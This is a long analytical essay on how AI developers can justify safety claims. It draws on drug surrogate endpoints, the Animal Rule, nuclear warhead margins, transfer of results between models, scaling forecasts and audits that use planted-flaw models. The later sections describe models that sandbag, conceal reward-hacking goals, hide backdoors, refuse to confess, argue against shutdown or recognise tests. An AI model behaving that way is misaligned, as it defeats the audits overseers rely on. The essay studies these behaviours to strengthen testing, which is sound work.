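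Regulators sometimes approve a drug before this evidence exists and require the company to collect it afterwards. The FDA approved flosequinan, a heart failure drug, because it helped patients exercise for longer, on condition that the manufacturer completed a trial of its effect on deaths. The trial found that the drug raised the risk of death by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it. Such a condition protects later patients, but it did not protect those who took flosequinan during the trial. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) reports that many drugs that receive accelerated approval based on a surrogate never reach full approval.

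### Approval on animal evidence

A company cannot run an outcome trial for a drug against smallpox or nerve gas, because researchers are not allowed to expose volunteers to a lethal agent and there may be no natural cases to study. In 2002 the FDA adopted the Animal Rule, which allows it to approve such drugs on evidence of effectiveness from animals.

The rule applies only when human trials of effectiveness would be unethical and field studies are not feasible. It sets four conditions:

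- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that scientists have characterised well enough for this purpose.
- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
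- Data on how the product behaves in animals and in people allow the company to choose a dose that should work in humans.

The company must still show in human volunteers that the product is acceptably safe, so the surrogate replaces only the evidence of effectiveness. To provide a margin, the FDA's guidance also states that people should receive, if safety allows, a dose that produces higher drug levels in the body than the fully effective dose did in animals.

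Approval also requires the company to plan a study of how well the product works in people, and to carry it out if an attack or outbreak makes it feasible and ethical. Patients must be told that the evidence of effectiveness comes from animals alone. The FDA can restrict distribution, and it can withdraw approval if a later study fails to confirm the benefit.

Tecovirimat, which the FDA approved for smallpox in 2018, has undergone such a check. In the animal studies before its approval, most treated monkeys and rabbits survived infections with related viruses that killed most untreated animals. The monkeys were infected with monkeypox virus, which causes mpox in people. In a later trial called PALM007, researchers gave tecovirimat or a placebo to 597 mpox patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The drug did not make their skin lesions heal significantly faster.

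The trial weakens the case for applying the animal results to people. It does not prove that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox, because it studied a milder disease and had too few deaths to show whether the drug saves lives. Researchers could run it only because an outbreak gave them patients.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Its weapons laboratories still have to assess every year whether ageing warheads would work. Since the early 2000s they have organised much of this work around a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

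Engineers list the points at which a warhead could fail and choose a quantity to calculate for each, such as the energy its first stage releases. The margin is the distance between the value they expect and the lowest value at which the warhead would still work. (In the uplift trials, "margin" meant the limit itself.) The uncertainty combines measurement error, differences between individual warheads and doubts about the computer model. Engineers divide the margin by the uncertainty, and a ratio above one means the warhead should work even if the true value is lower than expected by the full uncertainty. If the first stage must release at least 80 units of energy and engineers expect 100, give or take 10, the margin is 20 and the ratio is 2.

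How reassuring this is depends on what "give or take 10" means. The stage would fall short about one time in 44 if 10 is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, but only about one time in 23,000 if 10 is half the width of its 95% interval.

This ambiguity also arose in practice. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the laboratories disagreed about how to define and calculate uncertainty. The US National Academies reviewed the method in 2009 and called the framework sound and valuable, but criticised how the laboratories applied it. They wanted a clearer account of how the laboratories estimated and combined uncertainties and why their methods differed. The method also cannot assign a ratio to a type of failure that nobody has thought of.

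The computer models have to reproduce measurements from the past explosions, but scientists adjusted parts of the models to fit those same measurements, so a match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new test would be. The records also cover only the designs that the United States exploded, when those weapons were fairly new, so they give less support as warheads age or engineers change the design. The laboratories therefore take some warheads apart every year to look for defects and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

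### When a result can move to another population

Computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out formally when a causal result from one population holds for another. In *External Validity* (2014) and related papers, they draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every place where the two populations may differ. They then apply a set of rules to determine whether researchers can calculate the effect in the new population from an experiment in the old one and observations in the new one. If researchers can, they call the effect "transportable".

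In the simplest case, the populations differ only in some characteristic *z*, such as age, that people have before the treatment begins. Then

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*),

where the sum runs over the values of *z*, the star marks the new population, and do(*x*) means that an experimenter assigned the treatment. In words, researchers take the result for each kind of person from the experiment and weight it by how common that kind of person is in the new population.

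Suppose an uplift trial finds that AI helps people with laboratory experience more than people without it:

| | Uplift in the trial | Share of trial participants | Share of likely attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory experience | 2 points | 80% | 50% |
| Laboratory experience | 12 points | 20% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 4 points | 7 points |

The average would be under a five-point limit for the participants but over it for the attackers. These numbers are invented. The estimate also becomes less precise, because a fifth of the participants now determine half of it. With 400 people in each group, and success rates without AI of 5% for inexperienced people and 20% for experienced ones, the 95% interval widens from about ±4 points to about ±7.

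This calculation assumes that experienced attackers gain as much as experienced participants. If attackers are also more persistent than participants, and persistence increases the benefit, the formula gives the wrong answer unless the trial measured persistence too. Reweighting is impossible if the trial lacked one of the groups. The Active Site trial, for example, enrolled nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience, so it cannot provide the 12-point figure for experienced people.

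Researchers who apply a result from one population to another need to know why the populations differ as well as how, because adjusting for every visible difference can make the estimate less accurate. Pearl and Bareinboim describe two cities whose residents differ in language skills but not in age. The effect of the treatment depends on age, so the result from one city already holds in the other. Reweighting by language skills as a substitute for age, because the two are related, would introduce an error.

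A surrogate may also predict outcomes well in one group and badly in another. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), a surrogate's performance can change when patients in a new study differ at the start from those in the original study.

### What AI has and lacks

These fields rely on similar kinds of support, though in different proportions:

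| | Surrogate endpoints | Animal Rule | Nuclear warheads | Catastrophic misuse of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | How the disease and the drug act | How the agent harms and the product protects | Physics of the explosion | Partly known: the steps an attacker must complete |
| Past pairs of surrogate and outcome | Trials that measured both | Usually none for the disease itself | Models compared with over 1,000 explosions | None |
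| Stated margin | Smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit | Higher drug levels than were effective in animals | Ratio of margin to uncertainty | Sometimes a limit, but no measured gap to the real harm |
| Checks after approval | Trials of the true outcome | A human study, if an emergency allows | Yearly inspection and assessment | Monitoring and new safeguards, unless users hold the weights |

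Kaur thinks AI evaluation is at an earlier stage than medicine. In her account, medicine learned from disasters such as thalidomide that a trial supports only as strong a claim as its statistical power allows. It later learned from research on surrogates that a proxy is useful only if it predicts the real outcome in the target population. She thinks AI developers would lose less by adopting these standards now than by waiting until after a large failure.

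For ordinary product decisions, AI companies can collect past pairs of test results and user outcomes, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* applies medicine's trial-by-trial method to them. In its main example, which uses invented data, a company has records of 200 past changes and an *R*² of 0.6. A change would have to raise the test score by about 3 points to keep the risk that it fails to help users below 10%. The company could approve 14% of changes and reject 6% on test scores alone, but would have to try the other 80% on real users.

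The method was less useful on real data. In 183 headline tests, an AI model rated how clearly the old and new versions told readers what they would get. The change in rating had almost no relation to the change in how many people clicked (*R*² = 0.023). A new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one to be approved without a live test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. This is a weak test of AI evaluation in general, because clarity and clicks are different things, but it shows that the method can screen out a poor surrogate.

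Mixing different kinds of change can make a surrogate look much more predictive than it is. The same paper constructs two classes of change and finds that the test score predicts nothing within either class, but combining them gives an *R*² of 0.81. AI benchmarks could have a similar problem. If newer models score higher and are also more useful in practice, scores will predict usefulness across all models, even if they barely predict which of two models from the same generation is more useful.

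For catastrophic misuse, the closest thing to a past case that pairs a surrogate result with a real outcome is a comparison of written biology tests with laboratory work. AI helped a lot on the written tests but made no clear difference to whether people completed the laboratory work. This is a single comparison, and both the tests and the laboratory work are surrogates for the real harm.

The Animal Rule is the closest precedent for AI because it also applies when there is no data on the outcome itself. It relies instead on a well-understood mechanism, results from more than one species, and data linking animals to people. A developer could likewise use several proxy tasks and explain why each is at least as easy as the dangerous one. But if the animal results are misleading, patients who had no proven alternative receive a drug that does not work, and its safety in people has already been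 tested separately, whereas releasing an AI model because of a misleading proxy task itself creates the danger. Evidence of the same strength is therefore a weaker justification for releasing an AI model than for approving a drug.

An AI developer could borrow the ratio of margin to uncertainty more directly. In the student trial described at the beginning, the upper bound on uplift was 2 points and the limit was 5, so the margin was 3. If the developer thought that the differences between students and attackers, and between the exercise and the real procedure, could add as much as 6 points to the uplift, the ratio would be only 0.5. The 6 points would be a judgement, but a reviewer could challenge it if the developer published it.

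Developers could also report how often their tests catch models they already know to be dangerous. Kaur notes that companies routinely build such models as positive controls but almost never publish this figure. Without it, a reviewer cannot tell how much weight to give a new model's passing result.

A company has to plan checks after release, because once it starts approving changes on test scores alone, it stops measuring how those changes affect users and won't notice if the scores stop predicting those effects. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* recommends still putting a random share of the approved changes through a live test. Nobody can run a live test of a catastrophe, but a company can audit earlier steps, for instance by having experts read a random sample of conversations that its misuse filters had passed as harmless.

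## When do results on one model hold for another?

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from a model that differs in some way from the one people will use. A developer may have results from last year's model, from a small trial version, or from a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. Safety teams often test a helpful-only version. Outside researchers often use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because they can retrain them and study them from the inside. Each substitution needs its own linking assumption:

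| Model tested | What the developer infers | Linking assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | The new model is no more dangerous | The new model has gained little in the ability that matters | Understates danger, because new models are usually more capable |
| Smaller model | How capable the full-sized model will be | The trend with size continues | Either direction, and may miss abilities that appear only in large models |
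| Early checkpoint | The finished model is much the same | Later training adds little | Understates ability, and can mislead either way about behaviour |
| Helpful-only version | The most that a determined user could get from the released model | It can do everything the released model can | Overstates the help users get |
| Open-weight model | A closed model has the same ability or weakness | Similar training produces similar models | Understates ability if the closed model is stronger, but may overstate how easily attackers get past safeguards |

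Only the helpful-only version normally errs on the side of danger, as a surrogate should.

### From a stronger model to a weaker one

Suppose a developer removes a model's refusals and filters, gives it better tools and more computing time than any user will have, and asks experts to complete a proxy task with it. If the experts fail, people with the released version should fail too, because the experts could have tried anything those people might try, with fewer obstacles. In the notation of the student trial, *T* − *S* is zero or negative, so an upper bound on *S* is also an upper bound on *T*, and the developer doesn't have to estimate the difference.

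For this to work, the surrogate has to be at least as good as the released model at this kind of task. The testers must be at least as skilled and persistent as any attacker, and the proxy task must be no harder than the real one. The argument also runs in only one direction:

| | The surrogate fails | The surrogate succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate stronger than the released model | The released model should fail too | The released model may or may not succeed |
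| Surrogate weaker than the released model | The released model may or may not fail | The released model should succeed, unless safeguards stop it |

A weaker surrogate is therefore useful for warning of danger. If an early checkpoint completes a dangerous task, the developer has little reason to expect the finished model to fail at it. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, as with the models in the 2025 laboratory trial.

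The surrogate, a helpful-only version of the model, may be weaker than the release version. Retraining a model to stop refusing might make it slightly worse at other things, or the developer might build the helpful-only version from an early checkpoint and then keep improving the release version. The developer can check by giving both versions harmless tasks of the same kind as the proxy task. If the helpful-only version does worse on those, its failure on the proxy task doesn't show that the release version would fail too.

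Results also depend on how much computing time a model is given. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) limited models to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task to compare them over time. In its longer attack simulations, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and it expects that models would have done better still with more. An attacker who uses more tokens than the tester did is using a stronger system than the one tested. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concedes that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, except in AI research, where the company does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

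The testers' advantage also has to last. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a safety case based on this advantage depends on keeping the model's weights secure. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them if the developer has published them, can do whatever the testers did.

A capable model might also fail on purpose. Testers can check for this by training it on correct solutions and seeing whether its score jumps, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples to train on. No examples exist for a type of attack that no human has thought of.

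### Why tendencies do not follow

The argument works for abilities because an attacker looks for the best result a model can give, and lifting a restriction never takes a result away. A tendency is what the model does when nobody is pushing it towards the harm, such as misreporting its own work. More ability or fewer restrictions can make a tendency stronger or weaker, so no version is reliably the worst case. A helpful-only version is an especially poor guide, because its developer has trained it to behave differently. (Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave serve another purpose, which is to test the tests.)

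Google's Gemini 4 Argon improved on some tendencies and not on others compared with earlier Gemini models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the new model invents facts less than a third as often as before and is less inclined to persist with tasks it cannot do. It is also much more likely to recognise that it is being tested, which makes the good results harder to interpret. Someone who had studied only the earlier models could not have predicted this combination by assuming that stronger models generally behave better, or that they generally behave worse.

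Mowshowitz complains that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. A claim that a new model behaves no worse than its predecessor means little unless the developer names the predecessor and the measures beforehand.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by arguing that its model lacks the ability to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind did this in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could both understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, so the company did not have to show that the model had no tendency to scheme.

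In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers challenge the first requirement, stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, one change to a privileged system caused the damage without anyone hiding anything. If an AI model with similar access could do the same, its lack of stealth would offer little reassurance. This is a strong objection to the general claim, but it matters less when the deployed model has no such access.

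### Predicting large models from small ones

Before a large model exists, its developer can only extrapolate from smaller ones. This works best for training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With plenty of training data, the loss falls with the number of parameters *N*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, roughly as

*L*(*N*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a*.

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The developer estimates *E*, *A* and *a* from small models and puts in a larger *N*. DeepMind researchers published estimates in 2022 that are close to *E* = 1.7, *A* = 400 and *a* = 0.34. With these values, models with one, ten and a hundred billion parameters would have losses of 2.05, 1.86 and 1.77. Each tenfold increase in size divides the part of the loss above *E* by about 2.2.

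Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and safety doesn't depend on it directly. To predict success on a task, researchers usually fit a second curve, from loss to the task score. Most of the difficulty comes from this second curve, because a gradual improvement in loss can produce a sudden improvement in the score. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes the task in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. If the small models all score close to zero, their scores do little to help predict where the rise begins. Counting completed steps helps, provided that the task divides into steps and the larger model uses the same ones.

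Published attempts to predict large models' performance from small ones have had mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues predicted the performance of two larger models using small models that took about 1% of the computing power. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two sets of training data would produce the better model with a billion parameters, and were right about 80% of the time. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing results and found that task performance followed a simple scaling law closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter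 the trend completely.

These studies used ordinary benchmarks and models far smaller than current frontier models. An error of 2 percentage points is small on a test where models score 60%, but if the highest acceptable success rate on a dangerous task is 5%, the same error could change whether a model appears to meet that limit.

Companies rarely disclose the size of frontier models, so forecasters often extrapolate from release dates instead. AISI does this for hacking tasks. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, far exceeded the trend.

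AISI cannot measure precisely how far off the forecast was. Only six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5 million token limit. Scores this close to the maximum are also a poor basis for predicting how the next model will perform.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a forecaster should earn trust through a record of correct predictions, but that a dangerous model may arrive before there have been enough generations of models to build that record. They also say developers should track everything that improves a model, including better algorithms and data, because a forecast based only on computing power leaves out the other sources of improvement.

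### Two checkpoints of one model

Even two checkpoints of the same model can be hard to compare. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) tested one checkpoint on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10.

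The observed success rate doubled, but these scores show neither that the newer checkpoint is better nor that the two are equally capable. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.18, and a 95% interval designed for small samples puts the change in the success rate between a fall of 12 percentage points and a rise of 60.

A developer who wanted to reuse the April result would have to show that the two checkpoints are nearly the same, and ten attempts are far too few to do that. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, it would take about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the newer checkpoint is at most 10 points better would take about 300 attempts with each, even if they were equally good. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so 300 attempts could use up to 30 billion per checkpoint.

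The first checkpoint never finished AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's April post does not report how many attempts the first checkpoint made. If it made ten, an exact test combining the two simulations gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. A real improvement is therefore more likely than the first comparison alone suggests, although the *p*-value warrants caution if the decision to combine the simulations came after seeing the results.

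The difference matters because partner organisations received the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack…*. The April result was therefore evidence from a surrogate, even though the model had the same name. AISI concludes that later versions of a model can noticeably change an estimate without any new release.

The predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, would have been an even worse guide. It never finished "The Last Ones" in ten attempts, which puts a 95% upper bound of 26% on its success rate. That bound is correct for Opus 4.6, but the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had a success rate more than double that bound. Partial progress was a better warning sign, because Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint.

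Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system.

### Safety buffers

Developers cannot run every test on every version, so they often leave a gap between the ability that triggers a warning and the ability that would be dangerous. Google DeepMind calls the first an alert threshold and the second a critical capability level. According to the external review of its scheming case, the company explicitly assumed in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

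In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and for every three months of further training. The April 2026 version instead requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe. Checkpoints count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. The EU's code of practice also makes some allowance for models similar to one already assessed.

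The necessary size of the buffer depends on the rate of progress and the time between tests. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the next test is *t* months away, the alert threshold must be no higher than 2^(−*t*/*d*) times the danger level. Suppose danger begins when a model can reliably complete hacking tasks of a certain length. The table shows how high the alert could be, as a share of that length, for several measured rates:

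| Measured doubling time | 3 months between tests | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research, since 2024) | 69% | 48% | 23% |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 4.2 months (METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates it) | 61% | 37% | 14% |

The figure from Lyptus Research, a safety research company, comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used METR's method with a 50% success rate, while AISI used 80%, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

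In November 2025, a developer planning to test every six months would have set its alert at 59% of the danger level, based on AISI's estimate of the rate of progress at the time. Three months later, well before the next test was due, AISI estimated a faster rate, at which a model just below the alert would have reached the danger level in three and a half months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that rate. A buffer therefore has to allow for errors in the estimated rate of progress as well as for the progress itself.

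Google DeepMind describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. Measured in task length, a threshold at 41% of the danger level would be much more than marginally earlier. But Google does not define its critical levels by task length, and a small difference in scores on Google's tests might mean a large difference in capability. The company also says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. These figures are a reason to ask Google how large its buffers are, but they are not evidence enough to conclude that the buffers are too small.

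In at least one case, a warning about earlier models came before a more worrying finding about a later one. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's conclusion that Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. Mowshowitz quotes Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which the company could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyber attacks and for biological information.

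This is only one success, and it depends on Google's own judgement of where its models stand. Once several models in a row have set off an alert, it no longer helps to predict when the danger will arrive. The framework allows Google to change the threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but each increase shrinks the buffer, so Google should publish its reasons.

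A steady average rate would not guarantee a warning either. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a single cause, such as a better training method, could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together. In that case, no interval between tests would be short enough to give a warning. If the risk is misuse, the developer can still catch the problem by testing the finished model before release. If the risk is that the model might act against its developer's wishes, the danger could begin during training or when staff start using it, and a test before release would then come too late.

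The company also decides whether a new version has changed enough to need a full assessment. The newsletter frontierrisk (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the clearer procedure for new versions but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", without saying when. With ten attempts for each of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, for example, one company could call the difference noise and keep its old assessment, while another could call it a material improvement and start again.

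The reviewers of the scheming case want the developer to state in advance what behaviour would make the safety case invalid. They think this is especially important because the developer is trying to add some of the abilities the model lacks. A model that understands its own situation better is a more useful product, so an argument that depends on the model lacking that understanding is likely to become invalid as the company improves the model.

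## What do models with planted flaws show about a test?

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model has no serious flaw or the audit missed one. Chemists have the same problem when a test for a contaminant comes back negative, so they also test a positive control, a sample to which they have added the contaminant. If the test misses it there, the first result means little. The equivalent in AI is a planted-flaw model, which researchers train to have a known flaw. They often call it a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

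### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate, *q*₁, is the probability that an audit reports a flaw in a model that has it. The false alarm rate, *q*₀, is the probability that it reports the flaw in a model that doesn't. A flawed model therefore passes with probability 1 − *q*₁ and a sound one with probability 1 − *q*₀, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

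This is the ratio used earlier for a run of benchmark prompts, except that the whole audit now counts as one trial.

A test needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, because an auditor who flags every model will catch every flawed one. In the red-team example from Kaur, a clean result divided the odds of danger by nine because the test caught 90% of dangerous models and flagged only 10% of acceptable ones. If it flagged 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result would divide the odds by only 1.5, and five independent clean results together would be weaker evidence than one from the original test.

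The false alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. An upper bound is enough, since overestimating false alarms only makes a clean result look weaker than it is. Overestimating the detection rate is more dangerous, and could happen if the real model distinguishes the test from ordinary use and the planted-flaw model does not.

### How researchers plant a flaw

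Hubinger and colleagues made the method well known in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They planted backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, and found that these behaviours could survive safety training. They also measured the behaviour without the trigger to check that the model had not learned to misbehave all the time.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted flaws in models in two common ways. One was training on conversations in which an assistant shows the flawed behaviour, and the other was training on invented documents that describe the model as having it. Many of the resulting models admitted their flaw when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess.

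Researchers plant flaws because they seldom have natural examples they can be sure of. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that when misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about the model, and other differences are hard to control. The shortage is severe for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but probably insufficient by themselves.

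### Three teams out of four

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective based on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

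Three out of four is a detection rate of 75%, with an exact 95% interval from 19% to 99%. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result would have these effects:

| Detection rate | A clean audit divides the odds of a flaw by | Chance of a flaw afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% (lower limit) | 1.2 | 45% |
| 75% (observed) | 4 | 20% |
| 99.4% (upper limit) | about 160 | 0.6% |

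A cautious reviewer would use the lower limit, at which a clean audit barely changes the odds of a flaw. Supporting a stronger claim would take many more models with planted flaws. If auditors found the flaw in 29 out of 29 such models, the detection rate would be at least 90% at 95% confidence, and a clean audit would divide the odds by at least ten. To divide the odds by a hundred, auditors would have to find the flaw in 299 out of 299. The rule of three applies here too, with missed flaws in place of failures.

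Even the wide interval leaves out two uncertainties. One is how much flaws vary in difficulty. All four teams examined the same model, so the interval covers only differences between teams. With 300 teams, the researchers would have known almost exactly how hard that flaw was to find, but little about how hard another flaw would be to find.

The game also contained no sound models, so a false alarm rate of zero is an assumption. If the rate were 30%, a clean audit would divide the odds of a flaw by 2.8 at the observed detection rate. At the lower limit of the detection rate, a clean audit would slightly raise those odds, because a flawed model would be more likely to pass than a sound one.

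Automated auditors did worse on the same model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If the auditors never raised false alarms, finding nothing would divide the odds that a model has such an objective by about 1.1 for the single agent and 1.7 for the combined system.

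### Adding models with nothing wrong

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit at AISI that included sound models alongside flawed ones. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not underperform. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

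The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three sound models. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two models correctly.

With three false alarms in three chances, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 29% to 100%. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate rates. But the result shows that an audit can go badly wrong when sound models also look strange. If the earlier blind audit had included such models, it might have raised several false alarms alongside its three successes.

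Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score after training did not reliably show that a model had been hiding its ability. This matters less for an inability claim, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can use the higher score without knowing why the first was low.

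Anthropic designed a similar check of its own pre-release audit, using a lighter version of the procedure. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, had to tell three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's internal work from two ordinary ones. The sabotage was not concealed, so an audit that fails this check is clearly inadequate, but passing would show only that the audit can find an unconcealed flaw. With only five models, an auditor who knew that three were trained to sabotage would also have a one in ten chance of getting them all right by guessing.

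If auditors compare planted-flaw models with models that had no extra training, they may detect the training instead of the flaw. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) avoids this by pairing each of its five planted-flaw models with a control trained on the same user prompts but with good answers. The flaws, which include arguing against being shut down and leaving out a safety warning, appear only when the prompt suggests little oversight.

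### Fifty-six flawed models

AuditBench addresses the problem of relying on one flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

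The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination of planting and concealment and 22.2% for the hardest. If these were detection rates with no false alarms, an audit that found nothing would divide the odds that the model was flawed by 2.1 in the easiest case and by 1.3 in the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest models, which would divide the odds by more than seven. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

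These figures are not quite the detection rates in the formula, because every AuditBench model has a flaw and the agent always submits guesses. The agent never reports that a model has no flaw, so nobody can count false alarms. A stronger agent might also find more of the flaws.

The benchmark is more useful for calibrating an audit. Some tools revealed useful clues when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent, which ignored the clues, misread them or followed false leads. On the hardest models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 additional tools than with none. A developer therefore has to measure the detection rate of the whole audit, including the people or agents who interpret the output, rather than just list the tools used.

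### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The main objection is that a planted flaw may be shallower than one that develops during ordinary training. Researchers usually add it at the end, through brief training on one subject, and this may leave traces that a natural flaw would not. Suppose an audit finds 90% of planted flaws but only 45% of natural ones. A clean result would then divide the odds that a model has a natural flaw by about 1.8, rather than by the 10 that the planted-flaw rate implies.

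*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence of such marks. It compared the internal activity of 33 planted models with that of the originals as both processed unrelated web text. The difference alone often revealed the subject of the extra training. An agent with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces, which suggests that they arose because the training was so narrow.

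Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection more directly. They planted harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking, in 61 small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One interpretability tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. It did so 10.8% of the time when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, and 16.3% of the time when the model had picked up the quirk by training on another model's answers. Since the quirks were about equally strong, the method of planting must account for much of the difference. But these models had only about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a preference for Italian food may not be hidden the way a dangerous goal would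 be.

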